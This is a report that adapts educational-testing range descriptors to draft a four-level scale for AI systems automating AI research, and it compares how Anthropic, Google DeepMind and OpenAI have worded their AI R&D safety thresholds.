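# Drafting range descriptors for a threshold on AI automating AI research

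## What a range descriptor is and how one is written

A range descriptor describes the performance found across one level of a scale, from the weakest work that belongs in the level to the strongest. The term comes from educational testing. American test developers write range descriptors to give a word like "proficient" a definite meaning in fifth-grade mathematics, for example, and to show question writers what their questions should measure.

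Several AI companies have published safety policies based on thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. They set these thresholds in advance because strong safeguards take time and money that most models don't warrant, and because a company can more easily bend a judgement made in the week of a release than a promise made a year earlier. One threshold covers AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of building more capable AI models, from choosing ideas to writing code, running experiments and analysing results. A model that could do this work might bring on other dangerous abilities sooner, perhaps too fast for anyone to test for them. But the companies describe this threshold in general terms, which give little idea of what performance looks like as a model approaches it. This report aims to draft the missing descriptions as an exercise, and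 they are not any company's policy.

Writers of range descriptors work mostly from test results. Testers give a model a task suite, which is a fixed collection of tasks, each with instructions, a computing environment and a rule for scoring the outcome. A score alone doesn't mean much, so testers often also collect a human baseline, a record of how well and how fast skilled people do the same tasks under similar conditions. Suites tend to reach saturation eventually, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer tells them apart.

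### Four kinds of descriptor

Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, every US state had to sort pupils' test results into at least three levels and describe each level in words. *A Guide to Understanding and Developing Performance Level Descriptors* (Perie, 2007) divides a standard of this kind into a name, a written description and a minimum score, which testers call the cut score. For years people used "descriptor" for anything from guidance for question writers to the paragraph on a pupil's report. In 2012, Egan, Schneider and Ferrara sorted descriptors into four types. *Reporting Achievement Level Descriptors for the National Assessment of Educational Progress* (Michaels, Egan and colleagues, 2018) summarises their framework for the board that oversees the main US national test.

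| Type | Content | Usual writers | When | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A short general statement of what reaching a level means | Policymakers, often with a panel | First | Sets how demanding each level is |
| Range | A detailed account of performance across a whole level, topic by topic | Teachers and subject experts | Before the test questions; revised once cut scores exist | Guides the question writers |
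| Target | An account of performance that only just enters a level | Subject experts, or the panel that recommends the cut score | With or after the range descriptors | Guides the decision on where the line falls |
| Reporting | An account for the public of what a result means | Subject experts with pupils' results in hand | After the cut scores | Helps parents, teachers and officials read a score |

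Some testing bodies call the target descriptor a "threshold" descriptor. "Target" is less confusing here because "threshold" already has a meaning in company policies.

Writers who start on the descriptors after the test is finished can only summarise what pupils happened to do. Smarter Balanced's *Initial Achievement Level Descriptors and College Content-Readiness Policy* (2019) describes an attempt to write the descriptors before the test. Smarter Balanced, a group of states that share a test, brought teachers and university staff together in October 2012, before its field test, so that the descriptions would shape the questions. The panel wrote the range descriptors first, then picked out from each one the skills a pupil would need just to enter the level. Those skills became the target descriptors.

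### One school standard, from policy sentence to cut score

Indiana's annual test for grades 3 to 8, ILEARN, is a small example of the whole process. A panel worked on the policy descriptors in May 2018, and educators drafted range descriptors over four days in June. In July, *ILEARN Policy Performance Level Descriptors (PLDs)* (Flores, 2018) asked the State Board of Education to approve the policy wording. Under that wording, pupils at Level 3, which Indiana calls At Proficiency, have met the standards for their grade and show "essential knowledge, application, and analytical skills". Pupils at Level 2 have "nearly met" the standards, with "some basic knowledge". Indiana uses the same wording for every subject and grade, so it is too general for a teacher to use to tell two fifth-graders apart.

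The range descriptors do that. One fifth-grade standard requires pupils to add and subtract fractions with unlike denominators, including mixed numbers. The second column below paraphrases the four levels in the Indiana Department of Education's *ILEARN Performance Level Descriptors* (2022). The third column adds examples that are not Indiana's.

| Level | What the pupil does | Example |
|---|---|---|
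| Below Proficiency | Picks out a model that represents the sum, with no regrouping | Choosing the diagram for 1/2 + 1/4 |
| Approaching Proficiency | Adds and subtracts where one denominator is a multiple of the other, with no regrouping | 1/3 + 1/6 |
| At Proficiency | Adds and subtracts with any unlike denominators, mixed numbers included | 2 1/2 − 1 2/3 |
| Above Proficiency | Finds a missing numerator or denominator | 1/4 + ?/3 = 11/12 |

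The next step is to write the target descriptor, which describes a pupil who has only just reached the level. The Indiana Department of Education's *ILEARN 2023–2024 Annual Technical Report* describes how panels of educators in 2019 worked out what separates a pupil just above the line from one just below it, and wrote a "just barely" descriptor for each level. The report concedes that this "is not an intuitive judgment". For the fractions standard, a made-up target descriptor for Level 3 could read: adds two simple fractions when neither denominator is a multiple of the other, as in 1/3 + 1/4, but is not yet reliable with mixed numbers. In the real descriptors published by Smarter Balanced, the third-grade range descriptor for fractions at Level 3 covers the meaning of a fraction, its place on a number line, simple equivalent fractions and comparisons of size. The target descriptor keeps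 one of these, representing a fraction on a number line with the divisions marked.

The Indiana panels set the cut scores by the Bookmark method. Each panelist worked through a booklet of test questions in order of difficulty and marked where that borderline pupil would no longer show mastery. Indiana used the common 67% standard for mastery, which places each question at the score where two thirds of pupils with that score answer it correctly. The panelists placed their bookmarks over three rounds, during which they saw their colleagues' placements and results from other tests. The panel's median bookmark, after some adjustment, became the recommendation. In fifth-grade mathematics, the bookmark for At Proficiency fell on page 23, which put an estimated 47% of pupils at or above the cut score.

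The descriptor comes first and the cut score turns it into a number, but the wording doesn't determine that number. In *ILEARN Through-Year Assessment Standard Setting and Recommended Cut Scores*, Schemel (2026) asked the same board in August to approve new cut scores for a redesigned test while leaving the 2018 policy descriptors unchanged. Under the new cut scores, 9.8% of fifth-graders were Above Proficiency in mathematics, against an estimated 22% under the old ones. Schemel warns against comparing the years because the academic standards and the test had both changed, but the example still shows that the same descriptor can be used with quite different cut scores. A company that publishes only a policy descriptor therefore still has most of the decision about its threshold to make.

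The last descriptors in the chain are written for the public. Smarter Balanced tells parents that a Level 3 pupil in grades 3 to 5 "has met the achievement standard" and is making progress toward mastery. The description no longer mentions fractions. By the standard of the 2012 framework, this is a weak reporting descriptor because it leaves out what the pupil showed on the test.

### Rules for drafting

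Perie recommends using as few levels as the purpose allows, typically no more than four. A test has a fixed amount of measuring power, which depends on the number and quality of its questions, and each extra cut score leaves less for the others. The AI scale drafted here has four levels, from short, automatically scored pieces of research engineering to the replacement of a company's research staff. Perie also relays advice against names like "approaching the standard", the kind Indiana gives its Level 2, because they fit every part of a level equally well and so blur its lower edge.

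The verbs should describe things an observer can check, such as "adds" or "identifies". "Understands" doesn't meet this test unless someone explains what a pupil who understands would do. Vague adjectives are as much of a problem. On word problems with decimals, Indiana separates its top two levels by the single word "complex". Such vagueness can make cut scores less consistent. Perie cites a study by Impara, Giraud and Plake in which panels without a clear definition of the borderline pupil recommended a wider spread of cut scores.

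The writer must also describe every level along the same dimensions, so that a reader can see what changes from one level to the next. Perie found states doing this in two ways. New Jersey expected its best readers to do something new, such as drawing details together to generate ideas. Puerto Rico expected the same skills more dependably, so a proficient pupil "usually" identifies the main idea and an advanced one does so "consistently". Either approach can work, but Indiana's fractions standard mixes them a little awkwardly. Its middle levels widen the class of sums, and then its top level switches to a different kind of problem.

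For AI R&D, the dimensions are breadth (the kinds of research work a model can do), length (how long the work would take a person), direction (how much people specify and steer the work), reliability (the share of attempts that succeed unaided) and cost (relative to the people replaced). Reliability is given as a percentage, where Puerto Rico uses the adverbs "usually" and "consistently".

Each level should build on the one below. Smarter Balanced treats its levels as cumulative, so a Level 3 pupil also has the skills of Levels 1 and 2. At the very least, adjacent levels must differ. In Indiana's fifth-grade document, the entries for At Proficiency and Above Proficiency are identical on place value and on arithmetic with decimals, so no question on those topics could separate pupils at the two levels.

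That leads to the last rule, which is that some task must be able to show the difference. Perie wants descriptors that stay within what the test covers but don't depend on one edition of it, because testers often replace questions. Perie also reports a usable criterion for choosing questions to illustrate a level. At least 65% of pupils in the level must answer correctly, and their success rate must be at least 35 percentage points above that of the level below. The same criterion could apply to AI tasks. Even an impressive-looking task doesn't help place the threshold if weaker and stronger models succeed at it about equally often.

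Perie recommends that a panel of five to eight people, including subject experts and policymakers, do all this. No such panel worked on the AI descriptors, which is a good reason to treat their wording as a first draft.

### Expectation or record

Testing specialists have long disagreed about whether a descriptor should set out what pupils ought to be able to do or what they have done. The oldest descriptors set out what pupils had done. Perie (2009), in *PLDs*, traces them to the national test of 1984, where the testers first fixed the cut score and then described the questions that pupils above it were likely to get right and pupils below it were less likely to.

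Perie thinks expectations should come first. If the description waits for the results, the policy depends on whichever questions happened to be on the test, and anyone who rewrites a description after the cut score is set has changed the standard. The opposing camp, which Michaels and colleagues associate with Green and Lewis, replies that a description should reflect what pupils demonstrated, because readers can otherwise mistake an expectation for a finding. Michaels and colleagues find this fault in the national test, whose results pages describe what pupils "should" do at each level, although readers would expect them to describe what pupils can do. Mercado and Egan found in 2005 that descriptors written before the cut scores did not match descriptors based on them. As a compromise, they proposed writing the expectations first, using them to set the cut scores, then adjusting the wording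 to what pupils on each side of a cut score can do.

The final adjustment seems sensible for schools but is harder to accept for a safety threshold. Suppose a company describes an automated AI researcher in advance, a new model fits most of the description, and the company then revises the description in light of what the model still gets wrong. The revision may be honest, and even correct, but an outsider can't tell it from a change made to avoid triggering the threshold. Never looking at results is also risky, because a description written from imagination may combine abilities that no real model will have together, and then the threshold would never trigger.

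### What changes when the subject is an AI system

Indiana could rank its questions by difficulty because pupils across the whole state had answered them. There is no similarly stable population of AI systems. The leading models are few, many are closely related, and developers replace them every few months. A model's results also vary with the tools and computing power that testers allow it. Testers often resort to ranking tasks by how long they take people, which may not match how hard the tasks are for models.

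The borderline model is hard to picture for the same reason. A method called Item-Descriptor Matching may suit AI better than Bookmark. *Matching the Judgmental Task with Standard Setting Panelist Expertise*, by Ferrara, Perie and Johnson, explains that panelists match test questions to descriptors, so they don't have to imagine a candidate who is barely in a level or estimate anyone's chances of answering correctly.

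AI task suites also go out of date faster than school tests. When Michaels and colleagues wrote in 2018, the national test's mathematics descriptors for grades 4 and 8 had not been revised since 1993, and Indiana's 2019 cut scores in mathematics lasted until 2026. An AI task suite can reach saturation within months. A clause that names a particular suite goes out of date with it, so a clause has to describe the work, and the suite can serve only as evidence for it.

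The unevenness of AI abilities is probably the most serious difference, because it undermines the rule that levels build on one another. A pupil who can subtract 1 2/3 from 2 1/2 can almost certainly add 1/3 and 1/6. The same reasoning doesn't work for a model, which may finish a programming job that would take an expert a day and then make a mistake in judgement that a new graduate would avoid. Perie describes a related mismatch in school tests, where a long list of separate skills implies that a pupil must have all of them, but most tests add up the marks, so strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another. The two rules will often give the same answer for pupils, whose skills tend to rise together, but they can give very different answers for models. A high average over a task suite may hide the one kind of research work that a model can't do and that delays everything else. Each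 dimension therefore gets its own clause in the AI descriptors, with its own evidence.

### Evidence marks

Every clause carries one of three marks. "Measured" means someone has published results from testing models on the kind of work the clause describes, or from recording them doing it in real use. "Extrapolated" means results exist for shorter, easier or related work, and the clause extends them along a trend or by analogy. "No evidence" means no published result is relevant to the clause, so it describes only what the threshold would require.

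In an invented descriptor, the clause "completes, in half of its attempts, a well-specified task that would take a person a day" might be marked "measured"; "in nineteen attempts out of twenty" might be "extrapolated"; and "at lower cost than the person, across every kind of research work" might be "no evidence". In the terms of the school dispute, a measured clause is a record of performance and a clause with no evidence is an expectation. When new results arrive, the mark changes but the wording does not, so readers can see that the standard has stayed the same. Even for a measured clause, a result from a task suite applies to real research only as far as the tasks resemble it.

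It is still unclear whether anyone has published range descriptors for an AI threshold. The testing literature discussed above is about school pupils, so it doesn't answer the question. The companies' published thresholds are closest to policy descriptors, like Indiana's sentence about "essential knowledge, application, and analytical skills".

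## What company policies say about AI automating AI research

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each publish a safety policy with at least one threshold for AI R&D, and all three have reworded their thresholds. The old versions still matter here because Anthropic and OpenAI later dropped their descriptions of junior research work and tasks of about a day.

### Anthropic: from one junior researcher to the whole research staff

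Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, of September 2023, had no threshold for AI R&D. Its closest equivalent concerned a model's ability to copy itself and keep going without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned that into a checkpoint, which prompts more testing but doesn't automatically call for stronger safeguards, and added an AI R&D threshold. A model could cross this threshold by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling, meaning growth in the computing power used for training, adjusted for better methods. Anthropic split these into two separate levels in March 2025, according to its own history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

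The entry-level researcher was a good policy descriptor by the standards of educational testing because a panel can picture the job. It can collect examples of what new hires do in their first year and ask whether a model could do them. Anthropic was also testing models on software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, so for a while it had a short task and a junior job as reference points below full automation.

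Models then got close to the entry-level threshold. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgement was more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which has no entry-level threshold. Instead, a model would cross the new threshold if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

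Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold just as it was becoming hard to say that its models were below it, which looks bad, but there is a reasonable defence. Crossing that threshold obliged Anthropic to identify the main risks from models pursuing goals of their own and to explain how it had reduced them. Version 3.0 keeps much of this safeguard. It has a separate threshold for AI systems with enough access and ability to carry out serious sabotage, and it requires a published Risk Report every three to six months whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. However, it no longer describes a level of research work below full automation, and Anthropic put nothing similar in its place.

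Readers pointed out that "compress two years" in the new sentence could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, or only doubling how much researchers get done, which needn't double the rate of progress. Anthropic replied that it had meant the first, and rewrote the threshold in version 3.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, on 2 April 2026. That version introduced the two-part test Anthropic now uses. On its website, Anthropic called the update a clarification that did not significantly change the substance. This slightly understates the change, since the new text added replacing the company's research staff as a second way to cross the threshold.

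In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4, which tightened the test. The threshold is now met in either of these cases:

1. Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five.
2. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. "Normal" here means both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

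Version 3.1 had only the first of the two comparisons in the second case, and required only that the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration. Anthropic explains the change with an example in which AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress decline, so the overall pace stays flat or falls. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend would most likely continue rather than turn into runaway acceleration. That makes sense if runaway acceleration is the only concern. But in this example the company has come to depend on AI for much of its progress, and people may understand less and less of how it builds its models. The sabotage threshold might cover that risk, but the automation threshold, as now worded, would not unless the models could also replace the staff.

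Anthropic worded the threshold three ways in five months, and it admits in the same changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The wording may change again. In early November 2026, the company was considering an update meant to preserve human control over the development of its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch story. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November, while the July test still applied, that it had met the threshold on the basis of expected progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation nonprofit METR had already called it plausible that the company crossed the threshold by July.

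The wording of the threshold determines when several of Anthropic's commitments apply. A model that crosses it counts as "highly capable" under the policy, and if the Risk Report on such a model is heavily redacted, it must go to an outside reviewer. By that point, Anthropic also plans to keep and analyse logs of all its critical AI development work and to finish several ambitious security projects. If it has a clear lead over its competitors when it develops such a model, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead.

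### Google DeepMind: one level for speed and one for replacement

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has had two AI R&D thresholds since its first version in May 2024. In that version, a model reached the lower threshold if it could significantly speed up research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the rate at which algorithms improve, and the upper one if it could automate the whole process of AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

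The wording had changed considerably by version 3, of September 2025. A model reaches the acceleration level if Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can "fully automate" what "any team" of Google researchers does to make AI better, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". Google released version 3.1 in April 2026 and still uses both levels. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model's abilities and risks, lists both as not reached.

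The revisions make the automation level easier to reach but the acceleration level vaguer. A system can now reach the automation level at roughly the cost of human labour, rather than a fraction of it, so Google would have to act sooner. The acceleration level lost its only number. "Substantially" could mean 30% or 300%, and "historical rates" could refer to the previous two years or the previous ten.

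The phrase "any team" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a model must be able to replace every team, or that replacing a single team is enough. A model might meet the second condition years before the first. A team that writes software to make chips run faster can often measure its results within minutes, so a model might take over that work long before it could replace a team that decides which kind of model to train next. The first reading seems more natural, especially next to "fully automate", but a company under commercial pressure and an outside critic could each defend the reading that suited them.

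### OpenAI: an assistant for everyone, then full automation

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, defined four levels of "model autonomy": Low, Medium, High and Critical. The High level included open-ended machine learning tasks in the company's own code that would take an experienced research engineer about one working day. A model could reach the Critical level by doing AI research fully autonomously. OpenAI's example was finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power needed for a given result.

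These levels resemble range descriptors more than anything in the current policies does. OpenAI removed the lower two in version 2 (April 2025), saying they played no part in its decisions. A safety team has nothing to enforce at a level that triggers no safeguards, but such a level can still help people outside the company judge how far a model is from the levels that do trigger them. The removal left outsiders with less information for making that judgment.

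Version 2 put AI R&D in a category of its own, called AI self-improvement, with two levels. A model is High if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI has polled its own staff on whether its models meet this description. A model is Critical if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI R&D and defines by either of two indicators:

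- The leading indicator is an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist.
- The lagging indicator is an improvement of one model generation, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, and the pace must be sustainable for several months.

This wording may not last either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the whole framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the immediate reasons, which were a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level. Astra was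 the first OpenAI model to be designated Critical in any category, but the designation did not cover self-improvement.

### Does the Critical level come too late?

Critics argued in May 2026 that OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement triggers too late and that nobody can measure it. The level's wording gives good grounds for these criticisms.

Read literally, OpenAI's lagging indicator would confirm that a model was Critical late. If "several months" means three, confirmation would come only after OpenAI had made fifteen months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace in three months. By then it would have produced about three new generations of models, each perhaps better at AI research than the last. Safeguards that started then would be protecting against models that the company had already been running for some time.

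There is no standard unit for a "generation" of models. Companies choose when to change a model's name, and the size of a step such as the one from o1 to o3 depends on which tests one uses. The leading indicator is also hard to measure. A superhuman chess program is simple to recognise because it beats everyone at chess, but researchers often disagree about which of two ideas is better, and it may take years to show that an idea is really good. OpenAI doesn't specify any test that an agent would have to pass to count as a superhuman research scientist.

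The best reply to the criticism that the Critical threshold is met too late is that either indicator is enough to meet it. OpenAI could designate a model Critical because of what it can do, before the company has sped up, and the lagging indicator would matter only if that first judgement was wrong. The High level also comes earlier and already calls for stronger security. There is also a case for setting the Critical level high, because under version 2 OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The threshold would soon lose support inside the company if it kept halting work on models that turned out to be harmless.

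OpenAI has since made a broader statement that relies less on measurement. In a September 2026 post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening and that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". A company can follow a rule about how it conducts research without first proving that a model is superhuman. But it would still have to decide how much human involvement keeps a process from being "fully autonomous".

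This reply addresses only part of the criticism. It avoids the lateness of the lagging indicator by relying on the leading one, which is harder to measure. The gap between High and Critical is also wide. A model could go from being a useful assistant to running month-long projects with occasional input from a supervisor, and OpenAI's framework would still give it the same label.

Anthropic has tried to avoid lateness by counting the acceleration it expects as well as the acceleration it observes. Zinner points out that a judgement based on forecasts is harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts private. A description of the work itself could give earlier warning without depending on a company's forecasts, if somebody can test the work.

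### The statements side by side

The table splits each statement into separate claims. An "ability" is something a model could do if asked, and an "outcome" is something that has happened, or that the company expects to happen, because people used the model. The Google entries use the September 2025 wording.

| Statement | Who is replaced or helped | How much of the work | Cost | Ability or outcome |
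|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024–25, lower level | One entry-level, remote-only researcher | The whole job | Not stated | Ability |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Nobody named | Enough to fit two years of progress into one | Not stated | Ability, defined by its outcome |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, replacement | All research scientists and research engineers | All of it | Within a factor of five | Ability |
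| Anthropic, version 3.4, acceleration | Nobody named | Enough to account for much of a doubling in the rate of progress | Not stated | Outcome, observed or expected |
| Google, automation | Any team of researchers improving AI | All of the team's work | Roughly the same, everything included | Ability |
| Google, acceleration | Nobody named | Enough to make progress "substantially" faster | Not stated | Outcome |
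| OpenAI, 2023, High | An experienced research engineer | Single tasks of about one working day | Not stated | Ability |
| OpenAI, version 2, High | Every researcher gains an assistant | As much as a strong mid-career engineer would add | Not stated | Outcome |
| OpenAI, version 2, Critical, leading | Research scientists, by implication | All of it, at a superhuman standard | Not stated | Ability |
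| OpenAI, version 2, Critical, lagging | Nobody named | Enough to produce a model generation in a fifth of the time | Not stated | Outcome |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use different terms, but each has a current threshold that depends on AI taking over research work completely and another that depends on faster progress. They disagree about whose work AI must take over and how much faster progress must become. Anthropic specifies a doubling, OpenAI specifies a factor of five, and Google gives no figure. The two figures aren't directly comparable because their baselines differ.

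None of the statements gives a success rate, and only the 2023 version of OpenAI's High level, which the company has withdrawn, gives a task length. Testers can measure these two things most easily, so a tester using the current thresholds would first have to decide what the thresholds imply about both.

### A policy descriptor for Level 4

Level 4 is the top of the scale drafted here, and the policy threshold for automation is its lower edge. Its policy descriptor combines what the companies' replacement thresholds have in common:

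> **Level 4, team replacement.** An AI system does all the work of a company's AI researchers and engineers, including choosing what to work on, at comparable cost.

This is a drafting exercise and no company has adopted the sentence. Several of its phrases need explaining.

"An AI system" may be many copies of one model, or several different models working together. Anthropic made a similar change between versions 3.0 and 3.1, from asking what "a model" could do to asking what "our models" could do. Companies already run models in large groups, and the risk is the same whether one model replaces the staff or fifty do so together.

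"Does" refers to how the system performs when someone gives it the job. A company could reach Level 4 without dismissing anyone, since it might keep its researchers as a precaution or to check the results. A threshold that required dismissals would therefore trigger far too late.

The phrase "researchers and engineers" follows Anthropic's wording. Naming only researchers would leave out the people who keep large training runs going, which is a large part of the work in a modern AI company. The phrase doesn't include lawyers, sales staff or the technicians who install chips in data centres.

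None of the three policies contains the phrase "including choosing what to work on," but it follows from them because some of the people in Anthropic's "entire set" of research scientists and engineers spend much of their time deciding which projects to start and which to abandon. A system that did everything else would not replace them. The phrase makes this explicit because readers can easily miss it and a company might be tempted to ignore it.

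"Comparable cost" means up to five times the cost of the people replaced. If a research staff cost $500 million a year, a system that did the same work for $2.5 billion would still count. The figure comes from Anthropic, the only company that gives one. Google's "approximately comparable" may well be meant more strictly, but a vague adjective here would cause the same trouble that "complex" caused in Indiana's mathematics descriptors. A high limit makes sense because a safety threshold should err towards triggering early, and because the price of running a given model has tended to fall quickly, so a system that costs five times as much as the people it replaces may not do so for long.

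The descriptor requires work as good as the current staff's, while OpenAI's leading indicator requires a superhuman scientist. A company whose AI system was only as good as its staff could still run thousands of copies day and night, so the lower standard seems the safer threshold.

### The missing levels below it

Anthropic writes after its threshold that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" that would trigger less demanding safeguards. The same words were in version 3.0 of its policy in February and version 3.1 in April. By July, Anthropic had revised the threshold twice and had not added an earlier one.

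Anthropic argues that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2024 it gave up on naming the tests in advance, because fixed tests might miss new risks or prove stricter than the risk required, and because its best tests kept changing. That is a good argument against writing a particular test into a policy, but a much weaker one against describing the work a model can do, since a description such as "completes a week-long project from a general request" doesn't depend on any one test.

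Range descriptors for the levels below Level 4 could fill part of this gap by supplying wording that somebody could use to set a threshold. Setting one also requires deciding which safeguards it triggers, which depends on how much risk a company or government will accept.

Laws, as well as voluntary policies, may soon need such wording. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in November for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Legislators who took up the idea would have to define how close a company was to that point, and "dramatic acceleration" would be too vague to enforce in court.

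### Five dimensions

Most of the scale's five dimensions come straight from the table, though two are hidden in single words.

**Breadth** comes from the column on who is replaced, which runs from one junior researcher to a team to everyone. Replacing more people means automating more kinds of work, such as preparing data, designing experiments, writing training code, repairing training runs, and interpreting confusing results.

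**Direction** is implied by the job titles in the policies, which never state who chooses the research questions. An entry-level researcher works on questions someone else has chosen and can ask a supervisor. OpenAI's imagined assistant also works for someone. A laboratory's complete staff includes the people who choose the questions, so a system that replaces all of them has no supervisor to ask. Who chooses the questions is probably the largest difference between Anthropic's 2024 threshold and its present one.

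The word "fully" refers to **reliability**. It has to mean something like "often enough that nobody needs to stand by and take over", rather than success on every attempt, because human researchers often fail and many good experiments give disappointing results. The success rate needed will depend on the work, since a failed experiment wastes some computing time but an unnoticed error in a training run can waste months. A writer who gives a percentage at least commits to a specific standard.

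**Cost** has its own column, although only Anthropic's replacement test and Google's automation level have entries in it. Without a limit on cost, a system could reach the top level by doing a researcher's job at a hundred times a researcher's pay, which no company could afford on a large scale. The comparison here is between the cost of running the model, plus the time people spend checking it, and the pay and overheads of the people it replaces. It excludes the computing power used for experiments, as long as the model and the people would use about the same amount. If the model needs ten times as many experiments to reach the same result, the cost of the extra experiments should be counted as part of the model's cost.

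**Length** has the weakest basis in current policy. It comes from OpenAI's withdrawn reference to one working day and Anthropic's old tests of two to eight hours. But any statement about replacing a whole job implies something about length, because researchers work on projects for weeks or months and have to remember why they rejected an idea two months earlier. A model that could do any one-day task might still be unable to do a three-month project.

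Quality is an obvious candidate for a sixth dimension, and OpenAI's term "superhuman" describes it. The scale leaves quality out because reliability already depends on it. A tester who counts successes must first decide how good a result has to be to count, and that standard belongs in the clause on reliability. The standard is hard to write for open-ended research, so some of the upper cells will be difficult to fill.

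### Four levels and an empty grid

The four levels are as follows:

- **Level 1, part-tasks:** completes short, fully specified, automatically scored pieces of research engineering.
- **Level 2, whole tasks:** completes well-specified research tasks of up to about a working day without help, at a stated success rate.
- **Level 3, supervised projects:** carries work of several days or more from a general request to a result, while people choose the direction and correct it.
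- **Level 4, team replacement:** does all the work of a company's AI researchers and engineers, including choosing what to work on, at comparable cost.

The scale has four levels because what people still have to do changes at each boundary. At Level 1, they divide the work into small pieces and write an automatic scorer for each. At Level 2, they hand over a complete task with clear instructions. At Level 3, they say roughly what they want and step in when the work goes wrong. At Level 4, they no longer have to do any of the work. Four levels also fits Perie's advice to school testers to use no more than four, but a low number isn't a sufficient reason by itself.

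The companies' statements, old and new, also fit fairly naturally into the upper three levels. OpenAI's one-day tasks of 2023 and Anthropic's tests of two to eight hours belong in Level 2. The entry-level researcher of 2024 belongs in Level 3, since even a junior researcher works for weeks on a project with a supervisor's help. OpenAI's current High level probably belongs there too, although it describes an effect on staff that a company might also get from a very large number of smaller tasks. The replacement thresholds belong in Level 4. Level 1 has no counterpart in the policies, but it is included because a scale that began with day-long tasks would leave out the simpler work that testers can measure most precisely.

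A fifth level could be added between Levels 3 and 4 for a system that replaces one team but not the whole staff. Google's automation level would fall there if "any team" is read narrowly. But the difference between one team and all of them is mostly a matter of breadth, which the breadth clause can record without an extra level. It would also be hard to find evidence for a boundary between "most of the staff" and "all of the staff" when there is so little for either. Levels 2 and 3 should stay separate because a model that succeeds only with a careful specification leaves people the skilled and time-consuming job of writing it, and a merged level would hide this.

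That gives a grid of twenty cells. Each will hold one clause of a range descriptor, with an evidence mark.

| Dimension | Question the clause must answer | Level 1, part-tasks | Level 2, whole tasks | Level 3, supervised projects | Level 4, team replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Which kinds of research work can it do? | | | | |
| Length | How long would the work take a person? | | | | |
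| Direction | What do people specify, and when do they step in? | | | | |
| Reliability | What share of attempts succeed unaided? | | | | |
| Cost | How does it compare with the people replaced? | | | | |

A real system is unlikely to fit one column on every dimension. It may be cheap enough for Level 4 but still need the instructions described in Level 2. The policy threshold has to depend on the weakest dimension, because a system that fails on any one of the five has not replaced the staff.

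### Why acceleration is a separate check

The grid leaves out acceleration, even though half of the current statements in the table concern the pace of progress. Faster progress is also most of what makes automated research dangerous.

A range descriptor describes work that a tester could set and mark, but no task that a model could pass or fail would show acceleration, such as a doubling of a company's overall progress. The evidence for acceleration comes from the whole company over many months, and it depends on how many people work there, how much computing power they have and how fast progress would have been without AI. The last of these can only be estimated. Two companies could use the same model and get different results because one had plenty of computing power for experiments and the other was short of it.

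Acceleration and replacement can also happen separately. A company might double its pace with Level 3 systems, by having every researcher supervise dozens of projects at once, while still depending on people to choose the projects. Anthropic based its November determination on expected acceleration and did not claim that its models could replace its staff. A Level 4 system might also take over all the work but speed up progress only slightly, if the supply of chips limited experiments. If acceleration were a sixth row of the grid, the company that doubled its pace would have a Level 4 entry in that row and Level 3 entries in most of the others. Under the rule that the weakest dimension decides, it would be placed safely below the threshold, which would be a serious mistake.

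The scale therefore has a separate check, which borrows Anthropic's July wording. A company has crossed its threshold, whatever the grid shows, if the rate of progress has doubled, or the company expects it to, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation, and the trend seems likely to lead to more acceleration. Otherwise, the company still has to look at the grid, because a system near Level 4 could produce the acceleration later, for instance when more chips arrive.

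## RE-Bench and the lowest level

The case for starting the scale with engineering goes back to *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), which reports hour-long interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers, conducted for the research institute Epoch AI. All eight thought that writing and debugging code would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas or interpreting results.

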